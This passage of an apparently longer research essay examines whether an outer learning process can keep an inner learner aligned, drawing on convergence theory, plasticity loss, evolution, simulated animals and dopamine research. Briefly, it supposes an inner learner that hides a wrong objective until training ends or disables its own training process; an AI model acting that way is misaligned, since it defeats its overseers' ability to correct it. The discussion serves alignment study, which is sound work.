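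Even where the information is missing, its absence doesn't explain what the agents did. An agent with no reason to choose might have hesitated or chosen at random, but the maze agent preferred the gem in nine trials out of ten. A network's biases and training history, which don't depend on what the designers intended, can give it a firm preference even when the rewards fit more than one objective.

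Firmly preferring the wrong objective can also be worse than being undecided. In Leike's bandit, a player who follows the wrong number earns 0.5 points in 100 pulls, while one who can't decide between the numbers and pulls at random earns 50. If the undecided player could ask the designer which number counts, for a 5-point penalty, it would earn 94.5. The player with the wrong objective has no reason to ask, and more skill would only help it find the wrong arm sooner. The objectives that fit the training rewards may even include some that a capable system would hide until training was over.

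New situations can contain clues about the intended objective even without reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved and reportedly generalized to the coin, though it received no information about reward there. Designers can also supply missing information. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single training objective with many specific requirements, each with its own test situations and passing standard, and checking the trained system on requirements it hasn't encountered before. This can expose an agent that seeks yellow things if one of the requirements concerns red lines. The paper leaves open how to choose requirements that capture what people want, and when success on some of them extends to the rest.

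## How much does the difference in speed matter?

The tree-chopping agent shows the weak point in Sotala's speed premise, because correction came too late even though training never stopped. Making the outer learner faster may not be the right remedy, since mathematically, a large difference in speed sometimes allows two coupled learning processes to settle.

### Why slowness can help

An outer learner judges a change by how the inner learner behaves afterwards. If it judges too early, the inner learner is still adapting, and the outer learner reacts to behaviour that won't last. In an invented example, the outer learner controls a setting x, the inner learner responds with y, and both change continuously:

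rate of change of x = 2x − 3y

rate of change of y = k(x − y)

The inner learner moves y towards x, and k sets its speed. If k is very large, y nearly equals x, so x changes at the rate 2x − 3x = −x and shrinks to 0. If k is 1, y lags behind, the outer learner overshoots, and the two swing back and forth, and the swings grow by about 65% per unit of time. x and y settle at 0 only if k is greater than 2.

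Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed pairs of processes that learn from noisy measurements at different speeds. In its standard form, the result guarantees that both processes converge, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- For any fixed outer setting, the inner process settles at one point, wherever it starts, and that point moves smoothly as the setting changes.
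- With the inner process at that point, the outer process also has a single resting point, which it approaches from anywhere.
- The steps of both processes shrink, slowly enough that they could still add up to any distance but fast enough for the noise to average out.
- The outer steps shrink faster, so that they become negligible next to the inner ones.
- The noise has an average of zero and limited variance, and neither process runs off to infinity.

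The best-known application is actor-critic learning, which uses an actor and a critic like those of the CoinRun agent. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) explains that the actor is almost fixed while the fast critic learns, and the critic's estimates are almost up to date when the slow actor learns from them. The paper also reverses the speeds, proves that this version converges too, and finds that it performs about as well. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Vidyasagar, 2026) notes that the equations for actor-critic learning are unstable at equal speeds but stable once the speeds are far enough apart.

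It is less clear how far apart the two speeds need to be. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) includes a term for the part of the critic's error that comes purely from the actor's movement. If the critic's steps shrink as 1/t^0.4 and the actor's as 1/t^0.6, this term shrinks as 1/t^0.4, which is about 0.004 after a million steps, ignoring constants. If the actor's steps shrink only as 1/t^0.45, the term is still about 0.25. *A Small Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (2022) proves convergence for a version in which both step sizes shrink at the same rate, and finds that artificially slowing the actor makes the final rate of convergence worse. A difference in speed can make a pair stable, but some pairs don't need it.

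Meta-reinforcement learning already has a version of this separation, because the inner learner adapts over many steps before the weights change. The outer learner can therefore assess the inner learner's behavior fairly. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the inner objective matches the outer reward. Its conditions exclude some of the cases that matter most here, such as training that can end with either a player who follows payouts or one who follows flashes. They also require an environment that doesn't change and an outer learner that never stops learning.

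### When the target moves

In a changing world, a slow outer learner can fall behind. A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows by how much. Let the gap be the outer reward that the inner learner loses per episode because its objective differs from the outer one. The gap grows by v in every episode, and an outer update every N episodes removes a fraction α of it. If the gap is g just before one update, it is (1 − α)g just after it and (1 − α)g + vN just before the next. It stops changing from one update to the next when

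g = (1 − α)g + vN, which gives g = vN/α.

With v = 0.01 and α = 0.5, if the outer learner updates every 10 episodes, the gap is 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 just before the first three updates and approaches 0.2. With updates every 1,000 episodes, it approaches 20. If an episode is worth at most 10 points, the inner learner in the second case has lost all of them before most updates, and the model no longer applies.

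The outer learner's speed matters only relative to the speed of the drift. Updating every 1,000 episodes is no worse than updating every 10 if the gap also grows a hundred times more slowly. Removing more of the gap with each update helps less than updating more often, because even after an update removes the whole gap (α = 1), it grows back to vN before the next one.

Real updates are also noisy. A large correction removes more of the gap but also responds more to chance. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derive a bound on the squared distance between a learner and a moving target. Once the effect of the starting point has worn off, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

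ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)².

Here η is the step size, σ² the variance of the noise, Δ the distance the target moves between updates, and μ a measure of how steeply the loss rises away from the target. The second term is the square of vN/α, with Δ in place of vN and μη in place of α. For σ = μ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the terms are:

| Step size η | From noise | From drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
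| 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.5004 |

Even with the best step size, some error remains. If the target moves eight times as far between updates, the smallest total error becomes four times as large. The proof assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss doesn't have that shape, so a network probably has more trouble following a target than the proof suggests.

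### Drift that the inner learner causes

In the simple model, v is constant, as if the world drifted by itself. But an inner learner can also cause the drift, as the tree-chopping agent did. Cutler and colleagues extend their results to data that react to the learner, such as credit scores that change because of a lender's earlier decisions. If the reaction is mild enough, the learner can follow an equilibrium, a setting that is best for the data that setting produces. Another lending rule might have led to better credit scores and better results, but the learner wouldn't necessarily find it.

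The gap can grow without limit if it widens faster as it gets larger. Suppose it grows by 1% of its current size in each episode, perhaps because an inner learner with a slightly wrong objective keeps moving into situations where that objective does more harm. Over the N episodes between outer updates, the gap is multiplied by 1.01ᴺ, and each update then halves it. The gap shrinks over time if 0.5 × 1.01ᴺ is less than 1, which is true for N up to 69. With N = 70, it grows from one update to the next. Under constant drift, a slightly slower outer learner would only have a slightly larger gap, but here the same small difference in speed can determine whether the gap disappears or keeps growing.

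### Habits that harden

The model also assumes that each update removes the same fraction of the gap. Sotala doubted that correction stays just as fast while the inner learner builds up structure. In the forum thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern gives an example. A network without memory or input learns that the left of two arms gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. Then the rewards swap. If training resumes, the network first has to undo everything it learned about the left arm, which can take a long time. It has to do this again after every further swap.

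The slope p(1 − p) from the earlier example with flashes gives an idea of how long. Let p be the network's probability of choosing the right-hand arm, which now pays 1, and suppose that each update raises the underlying number z by 0.1 × p(1 − p) on average. The number of updates needed to reach p = 0.5 is then:

| p at the time of the swap | Updates until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 130 |
| 1% | about 1,080 |
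| 0.1% | about 10,130 |

The network takes as long to return to indifference as it took to form its habit from indifference. So an outer learner that has trained ten times as long on the old arms takes about ten times as long to correct the network, even though the training algorithm is the same.

Larger networks can become resistant to change in other ways. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents tend to rely too much on early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. If early experience favours a proxy, this bias could make later evidence against the proxy less effective.

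A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to learn anything new, which is different from forgetting what it already knows. For example, a unit may output 0 for every input. Small changes to its incoming weights leave the output at 0, so gradient descent doesn't change those weights and the unit stays inactive. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a more general explanation, in which early tasks drive the weights into regions that gradient descent can't leave.

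*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for this decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

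Every model eventually became slower to learn. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens, in a model with 83 million parameters. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. The researchers also found a decline when they mixed the languages instead of presenting them in turn, so abrupt changes of language weren't necessary to cause it. They attribute the decline to the weights themselves because they had reset the optimizer, which stores information about recent updates, before each language.

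These models learned to predict text, without reinforcement, and were much smaller than the largest language models. The experiment shows that correction can become harder with long training, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to correct an inner objective. In the simple model, if α falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gap for N = 10 rises from 0.2 to 2, as it would if updates came one-tenth as often.

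Liu and Mou (2026) offer some reassuring evidence in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* They point out that most experiments on plasticity switch abruptly from one task to another, for example by giving every image a new random label. When they blended each task into the next, networks kept their plasticity far longer. They attribute this to the shape of the loss. After an abrupt change, the old weights may lie near a poor solution to the new task, where training gets stuck. If the change is gradual, the good solution moves a little at a time, and gradient descent can follow it.

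This favours Sotala's argument when the world changes slowly and updates are frequent. But an outer learner that updates rarely can turn a gradual change into an abrupt one, because by the next update the solution may have moved too far for it to follow. Long gaps between updates could then both let drift build up and make each correction less effective.

### When late correction is good enough

A late correction may be acceptable if the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argues that the designers then need only a good objective. When the world changes, the system may behave badly for a while, but continued training adapts it, and the total harm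 stays small.

The formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that one decision can change the overall outcome if all later decisions are aligned, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training can use new data. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

ρk√T.

The loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If ρ = 1 and we ignore constants, a delay of one decision gives a loss of about 100 over 10,000 decisions, or 1% of the 10,000 points at stake. With a delay of 100 decisions, the formula gives a loss of 10,000, which is all the points at stake, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the average loss to 1% would then take 100 million decisions, so a hundred times the delay requires ten thousand times as many decisions.

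Christiano derives this bound from a standard result on gradient descent, which holds when the loss is convex and so has no false minima. The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex. He argues informally that any difficulty in training would also handicap an aligned network, so the fair comparison is with the best network that training can find. Loss of plasticity complicates this argument, because a fresh network might learn something that the old one no longer can. The experiments Christiano knew of broadly agreed with the bound, and he was prepared to change his mind if others contradicted it.

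The guarantee disappears if one decision can do lasting harm. Suppose an inner learner with the wrong objective has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of doing something irreversible, such as disabling the training process. If the outer learner updates every 10 episodes, the chance that this happens before the next update is about 1%. If it updates every 1,000 episodes, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Faster updates reduce this risk, but even an update after every episode comes too late if the inner learner takes the first opportunity it gets. In the formula, such a decision makes ρ as large as everything at stake, so averaging over many decisions no longer helps.

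Christiano accordingly divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He thinks the low-stakes problem can still cause harm, because a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps could deteriorate if people didn't understand the steps. The fault would then lie in the training objective rather than in the speed of correction.

### How the outer learner loses its hold

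In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern expects the outer reward to recover eventually from an inner learner's mistakes, by changing the failed learners or abandoning them for more successful lines. This works only if such lines exist. The 30 Capture the Flag agents gave the outer learner alternatives to copy, but it would have none with a single system or a thousand copies that share the same fault.

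Gwern is more cautious in the forum thread, where he gives three ways the outer level can lose control of the inner one. The outer level may no longer exist, it may be too slow to matter, or something may change it, especially the inner level itself. Evolution, the extreme case of slowness, might take hundreds of thousands or millions of years to reshape human brains, and it would have no effect on a digital copy of a brain. Gwern also mentions machines that copy themselves with error correction. If the copies are practically perfect, selection has almost no variation to act on, so the machines could spread without meaningfully evolving.

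Developers usually freeze a language model's weights after training. This is the limiting case of a slow outer learner, because the outer learner makes no more updates. In the simple model, the gap then grows without limit, reaching 10 after 1,000 episodes and 100 after 10,000. But frozen weights can't drift, so the gap can grow only if the situations change or if what the inner learner keeps in memory shifts its behavior away from the objective. Clearing the memory removes the drift it caused, so clearing it every 100 episodes keeps drift from memory alone from adding more than 1 to the gap.

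A frozen inner learner may also adapt to a change without further training. In Gwern's example, a recurrent network that receives its past rewards chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times after the better and worse arms are swapped, then changes over. How fast it adapts depends on its training. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each otherwise gives 0. Each 0 from the previously better arm multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by nine. If swaps occurred about once in 10,000 pulls in training, it takes five zeros in a row to make a swap more likely than not.

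The player from the first bandit example who keeps a tally of hints is much slower, because that player assumes the arms never swap. After 100 pulls of the better arm, the tally favours it by about 80 hints, and cancelling them after a swap takes about another 100 pulls. So the inner learner, like the outer one, can have a long history to undo.

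## What do evolution and the brain show?

Natural selection and the brain's reward system are outer learners that nobody designed, and both are still running, but at very different speeds. Selection updates human genes once per generation, or roughly every 25 years, which gives a brain about 790 million seconds to learn between updates. The dopamine system reacts to a reward within a fraction of a second, and the resulting changes in the brain build up over hours and days. If a faster outer learner keeps an inner learner better aligned, people should stray much further from what selection favours than from what their own reward systems favour.

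### Sex without children

Selection favours a gene variant that leaves more copies than its alternatives. The matching measure for a whole organism is inclusive genetic fitness. It counts the organism's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely those relatives are related to it. By this measure, helping a sister raise two extra children is worth as much as having one extra child.

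Hardly anyone pursues fitness itself. People want sex, sweet food, status and company, which correlated with fitness for most of human history. Contraception then separated sex from reproduction, and people welcomed it. Women in South Korea now have fewer than one child on average, while a stable population needs about 2.1. Even at 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after three generations it is about 36% of the original size.

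Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this history as evidence that training a mind on a target doesn't produce a mind that wants the target. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds the example of sucralose, a sweetener people enjoy although it supplies almost no energy. They also stress that such outcomes are hard to predict. Someone who knew only that selection had favoured eating energy-rich food would not have guessed that people would pay for sweetness without energy.

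In a 2022 essay, Soares described a more specific danger, which he called the "sharp left turn". While a system is weak, its proxies and its target lead to the same behaviour. Early humans ate because they were hungry, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes anyway. Then the system's abilities begin to extend to many new areas at once, because the same methods of reasoning work in all of them and mistakes have consequences, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. Goals don't get this kind of correction, since someone who plans a happy childless life and gets one has no failure to learn from. Soares therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than alignment does, just as humans became able to understand fitness but didn't adopt it as their goal.

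This argument is compatible with Sotala's selection premise, because the proxies did increase fitness in the past. It counts mainly against his speed premise. Suppose that 1% of people carry a gene variant that gives them 5% more surviving children, perhaps by making them want large families. The odds of carrying it grow by 5% per generation, so the variant takes about 94 generations, or over 2,300 years, to reach half the population. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, less than three generations ago. So falling birth rates show that correction is late, but not that it is absent. Soares is concerned about what a capable inner learner can do in the meantime, such as editing its own genes.

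### Is training like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Much of his argument is about the limits of what selection can shape directly. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which could hold at most 775 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. Genes can specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but not most of what it will know or want as an adult. Ordinary training, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour. Pope thinks evolution is more like choosing a learning rule and a reward function, then training a new network from scratch in every generation.

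He also denies that modern people are like a trained system in unfamiliar surroundings. People who like ice cream grew up with it, and eating it rewarded them. They weren't raised on the savanna and then moved to a modern city. On this view, ancestral and modern humans are two training runs that use the same reward function on different data.

Pope attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture. Before language, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge began to accumulate at the speed of lifetime learning, which is vastly faster than genetic change. AI developers already keep what a network has learned and train it on the products of human culture, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden gains in AI.

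He disputes the step from evolution to AI training, but not the claim that people pursue proxies. His argument largely succeeds where training shapes behaviour directly. But meta-reinforcement learning has the two levels that he says distinguish evolution. Its outer learner sets weights that contain a learning rule, and the program erases what the inner learner has learned whenever a new task begins. Evolution therefore resembles meta-reinforcement learning more closely than it resembles ordinary training. If developers let the inner learner keep its memories or share them with other learners, they would also let knowledge accumulate, as culture did for humans.

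Even if the reply about ice cream is right and modern people learn to want exactly what their reward function reinforces, a mismatch remains between that function and fitness. Selection shaped the function for ancestral diets, and it now steers some people towards poor health.

### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that humans are not a failure by evolution's standard. There are about 8 billion people and well under a million other great apes, and human brains have helped human genes make that many copies. This makes humans a strange example to use for the claim that a clever inner learner with its own goals tends to ruin the outer objective.

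One difficulty is that selection depends on how gene variants do relative to one another, not on the size of a species' population. If every variant of a gene doubles its number of copies, none has gained on the others. Cannell can answer that the number of copies is still a sensible measure of how well the whole arrangement has served the genes, and by that measure it has served them very well.

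A more serious difficulty is that a high score doesn't reveal the objective. Parents who want their children to live will increase the population when medicine improves, whether or not they care about genes. The same parents may then have only two children because they expect both to survive. To find out what people pursue, we have to look at cases where fitness conflicts with their other goals. If men wanted as many descendants as possible, a rich man could pay for the upbringing of hundreds of children, and men would compete to donate to sperm banks. Very few do either. We can see this shortfall only by comparing the number of descendants people have with the number they could have, as with the food missed by the strong learner with a novelty bonus.

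Cannell is right about the score so far, which counts against any claim that a misaligned inner learner must quickly lower the outer reward. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the objective, so the two positions conflict mainly over the future. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion and then decline. That decline would be decoupling by the definition used here if people meanwhile got more of what they want.

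### Evolving rewards in simulated animals

Human evolution happened only once, and nobody can rerun it under different conditions. Researchers can do this with simulated evolution, although the simulated creatures are much simpler. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) gave each creature two inherited networks. An evaluation network, which stayed fixed for life, rated how good the creature's current situation was. An action network controlled the creature's behaviour and learned to repeat actions that led to better evaluations. Selection could therefore improve both the creatures' inborn behaviour and the standard by which they learned. Birth and death rates followed from what the creatures did and weren't set by the researchers.

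Evolution and learning helped each other in these experiments. The researchers then traced the history of one successful population to find out why it lasted so long and why it died out. They attribute its long life partly to the Baldwin effect, in which learning guides evolution. For example, creatures whose evaluation network favours plants can learn to approach them, and so live long enough for selection to favour descendants that approach plants from birth.

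Ackley and Littman found that a related process, which they call shielding, contributed to the extinction. Once good behaviour is inborn, creatures depend less on learning it, and selection on the evaluation network can weaken. Mutations may then spoil the evaluation without much immediate effect. The slope p(1 − p) from the earlier bandit example illustrates how good behaviour can hide a bad evaluation. A creature that flees from predators 99% of the time from birth rarely tries staying, so even an evaluation network that scored predators as good would have a pull on its behaviour about 25 times weaker than if it fled half the time.

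Shielding is a problem for the selection premise because the outer learner can lose control of the inner objective just when behaviour is good. The damage may matter only later, when conditions change and the creatures need to learn again.

Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found something closer to birth control in simulated agents that chose when to reproduce and learned from a reward based on energy. The agents learned to mate less, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers corrected this by adding a separate reward for each mating, which they compared to an orgasm. Learning with both rewards kept populations alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction. Because the researchers chose both rewards, the experiment doesn't show that evolution would have found the second one.

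Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left that job to evolution. Their agents moved around a walled area looking for food. Eating raised an agent's energy, while moving and simply staying alive lowered it. Agents with more energy were more likely to have a child and less likely to die. Each child started with a random policy and had to learn everything by reinforcement, but it inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes:

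r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (force of movement).

This is close to Pope's picture of evolution, because selection acts on what the agents find rewarding and not on what they have learned. The weights w_food and w_act started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the results depended heavily on how hard it was to find food. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation with several random starting points in each world:

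| World | Average lifetime in steps | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | almost always positive, mostly above 4 | strongly positive in two of five runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, food more spread out | 5,718 | consistently positive | positive or negative, slightly lower than in the standard world |
| Smaller, food closer together | 120,668 | slightly positive, rarely large | no clear tendency |
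| Food concentrated in the centre | 74,318 | almost no evolution | almost no evolution |
| Food patch that moves around | 6,794 | similar to the standard world | mostly negative in all five runs |

A reward for food evolved reliably wherever food was hard to get. In the easy worlds, agents lived long enough to reproduce no matter what they found rewarding, so selection had little effect.

The positive reward for movement is surprising because movement uses energy. A hypothetical agent with w_food = 4 and w_act = 1 that pushes with a force of 50, well within the simulation's limits, would receive a reward of 0.5 per step for moving. Agents in the standard world ate about once every 1,000 steps. In that time, the hypothetical agent would receive 500 for moving and 4 for eating, while its movement would use up all the energy in the meal.

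Kanagawa and Doya suggest that such a reward helps newborn agents, which have no useful experience and need a reason to move around. They also suspect that it disrupts agents that have already learned to find food. If they are right, the same inner reward helps a learner early in its life and harms it later. The outer learner selects the reward for its total effect, so the later harm can persist.

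The researchers then added poisonous food, which took away 0.4 or 0.6 units of energy (they report both figures), whereas a normal meal supplied 1. In most runs the agents evolved a positive reward for eating poison, though the reward for normal food was larger and stayed positive in every run. The world had room for three times as many normal items as poisonous ones. An agent that ate three normal items and one poisonous item would still gain 2.4 to 2.6 units, compared with 3 if it avoided the poison. That loss evidently wasn't enough for selection to make the reward for poison consistently negative within a few hundred generations.

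This supports a limited version of Sotala's argument. Selection tightly constrained the part of the inner objective that mattered most for survival, while the rest drifted. The parts that drifted could matter a great deal to a later agent with different abilities or in a different world.

### Dopamine as the slow learner

In the standard account, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. This signal changes the strength of connections between neurons, so the animal repeats actions that turned out better than expected. But activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflects recent choices, recent rewards and the value of each option. The prefrontal cortex seems to run a second system of reinforcement learning, which relies on this activity rather than on changing connections.

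In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that the dopamine system is an outer learner and the prefrontal cortex, together with the deeper regions that form loops with it, is an inner one. They proposed that dopamine trains the inner learner to learn by itself. To test this, they trained recurrent networks like those in their 2016 work on tasks from six areas of animal and human research, froze the weights and compared the results with the published data.

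One of these tasks distinguishes two kinds of learning. A player chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to room 1 with probability 0.8 and to room 2 with probability 0.2, and action B does the reverse. Each room then gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time. Suppose the player chooses A, ends up in room 2 despite the odds, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, while one that uses the structure of the task will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to room 2.

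Rats and people tend to switch, and so did the frozen network, even though the simple algorithm that trained it only repeats rewarded actions. In one trained network, the prediction errors closely matched those of a learner that uses the task's structure (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a learner that only repeats rewarded actions. In another simulation, the network learned faster when payouts were less stable, as people do, and its learning rate was thousands of times higher than the outer algorithm's 0.00005.

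In a third simulation, one of two targets gave a reward, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. After monkeys discover that one target has changed, their dopamine response to the other changes too, before they have tried it again. The network reproduced this because it had learned that the two targets always switch together, and its own value estimate goes into the prediction error.

So the inner learner supplies part of the signal that trains it. Overestimating a reward doesn't hide a failure, because an expected reward of 0.9 and an actual reward of 0.5 give an error of −0.4. But an inner learner that accurately predicts its own poor results produces no error, so nothing triggers a correction. An animal that expects 0.2 and gets 0.2 has an error of zero, even if it could earn 0.8 elsewhere.

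Wang and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general patterns in the data rather than fit exact values. Their simulations therefore show that their hypothesis could explain many findings, but other explanations might fit as well. They also left open how the inner learner detects rewards. It might rely on the taste of juice or on dopamine itself, in which case dopamine would be both the outer learner's training signal and the inner learner's evidence of reward.

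### Switching off plasticity in mice

A direct test has to interfere with the slow learner and the fast one separately. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) did this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. The mice licked left or right to choose between two spouts, one of which was more likely to receive a new drop of water. The better spout changed every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to follow recent rewards.

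Hattori and colleagues used a virus to give neurons in this region a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme the neurons need to strengthen their connections. It leaves existing connections intact. When the researchers switched on the light for three seconds after every choice during 30 training sessions, the mice were slower to learn how to use past rewards than mice without the protein. When they did the same to mice that were already experts, they found no effect on performance, and the mice could still follow each reversal.

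In other expert mice, the researchers silenced the region's activity on about 13% of trials. On those trials, the mice largely ignored recent rewards and relied on a habitual preference for one side. Their use of past rewards largely recovered on later trials. So, as in the trained networks, the mice needed changes to this region's connections to learn the skill and activity in the region to use it.

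This experiment is the best evidence that one brain region contains both kinds of learner, though it used groups of only five or six mice. Blocking the enzyme delayed learning but didn't stop it, and other forms of plasticity may have continued. Hattori and colleagues didn't manipulate dopamine, so the experiment doesn't show that dopamine is the outer learner's signal.

The mice and the networks also learned different rules: the networks learned to exploit uncollected water by alternating between the spouts, but the mice didn't. A drop stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it, so a spout that receives water with probability 0.1 per trial is more than 60% likely to hold a drop after nine trials without a visit. That is slightly better than the chance of finding water at a spout with probability 0.6 that the mouse has just emptied.

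The result with expert mice is the most interesting for alignment. Their inner learner worked normally for a session without this form of plasticity, much like a network with frozen weights. But the researchers blocked plasticity only in every other session, and the mice faced the same kind of task throughout. Nobody has yet shown what a brain's inner learner would pursue after weeks without correction, or how it would respond if a familiar reward no longer meant anything good.

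Later work is mixed. In *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) trained mice to link smells with outcomes. When the links stayed the same, the mice formed lasting memories that depended on plasticity in part of the amygdala. When the links reversed repeatedly, the mice learned to infer the new values quickly without that plasticity, but forgot them sooner. Recurrent networks made the same transition. This supports the idea that an inner learner develops when tasks keep changing.

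Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found evidence against one version of the theory. In a two-step task for mice, rewards strongly affected later choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome arrived did not. So the fast learner doesn't seem to get information about rewards through dopamine, at least in this task. The researchers reproduced their results with a model in which the fast learner in the cortex learned by predicting observations, and only the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, learned from reward errors.

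### Steering a learner from outside

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who works on neuroscience, has long defended a view with a similar division of labour. In a 2020 forum post, Byrnes described the cortex and some connected regions as a general learner that starts without knowledge of the world and builds a model by predicting its inputs. Circuits in older parts of the brain, largely determined by the genome, issue rewards throughout life, and the learner favours thoughts and plans that it expects to bring reward. Byrnes calls such a system a steered optimizer. It differs from Wang and colleagues' theory, in which training by reward produces the fast learning algorithm, because the genome supplies the algorithm and reward only directs it.

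His main case is an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge on rats that had never lacked salt. A lever appeared in the cage, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then injected them with chemicals that produce a strong need for salt. The next time the lever appeared, with no salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed at it.

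The lever had only brought them a disgusting taste, and they had never tasted salt while needing it. A learner that learns what is rewarding only from past experience would have stayed away from the lever.

Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns to recognise which activity in the cortex comes just before the taste of salt. The same activity occurs when a rat merely thinks of salt, so an innate circuit can respond to the thought. If the rat needs salt, the circuit gives a reward when the expectation of salt grows and a penalty when it shrinks.

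The reward has to depend on the change in expectation, or else the rat could sit still and enjoy thinking about salt. Suppose expectation ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing the lever raises it from 0 to 0.3, which gives a reward of 0.3. Forming a plan to go to the lever raises it to 0.8, for another 0.5. If the rat drops the plan, the expectation falls to 0, and the penalty of 0.8 cancels both rewards, so daydreaming earns nothing overall.

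If this is roughly correct, an outer process can correct a plan before the animal carries it out, which is much faster than waiting for the results. It would also help with Scholl's worry about an inner learner that pursues its own estimates, because innate circuits can check those estimates against the body's needs. The genome doesn't have to encode anything about levers for this to work, as long as there is a reliable signal that the learner is thinking about salt.

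Byrnes has since marked the post as outdated and said that it gets many details wrong, but he became more confident of the basic mechanism. Other experiments show its limits. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty, they didn't favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The innate circuits seem to respond well to outcomes the animal expects immediately but poorly to those several steps away. If so, they give the least guidance on long plans, where a capable inner learner has the most freedom.

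A commenter on the post disputed the claim that evolution had succeeded in giving the rats a goal. The commenter argued that selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, but the rats ended up with no concept of it. They instead acquired complicated machinery that includes a response to salt, and this response looks simple to people because people have similar machinery. The objection is correct about fitness, but it concerns a different pair of learners. The salt circuit is a proxy for fitness, but during the rat's life it still directs the cortex towards what the body needs.

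### Why failures inside the brain seldom kill

Scholl had expected fast learners in the brain to go wrong often enough to kill people, and he was puzzled that they rarely do. One possible reason is that dopamine and innate circuits correct them frequently. But a misaligned learner can still look functional, as the other commenter replied, so survival is poor evidence of alignment.

Births are better evidence than early deaths, because having children is useless or even inconvenient for many goals. If people's learned goals have drifted from what selection favours, births should be affected long before early deaths are. The history of contraception appears to fit this prediction.

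Selection has also had hundreds of millions of years to remove brain designs that often killed animals before they could reproduce. The low failure rate of existing brains is therefore weak evidence of how often a newly engineered combination of slow and fast learners would fail, since it hasn't been through that selection.

Addiction seems to be an example of a failure that does kill. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of how it could arise from ordinary learning. Normally the prediction error shrinks to zero as the brain comes to expect a reward. Suppose a drug produces a dopamine signal that can't fall below D, however much the brain expects. With a learning rate of 0.1 and D = 1, every dose then raises the drug's estimated value by at least 0.1, so the estimate grows without limit. A natural reward of 1 would never raise the estimate above 1. A later experiment with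 cocaine in rats contradicted one of the model's predictions, so the model is at best part of the explanation.

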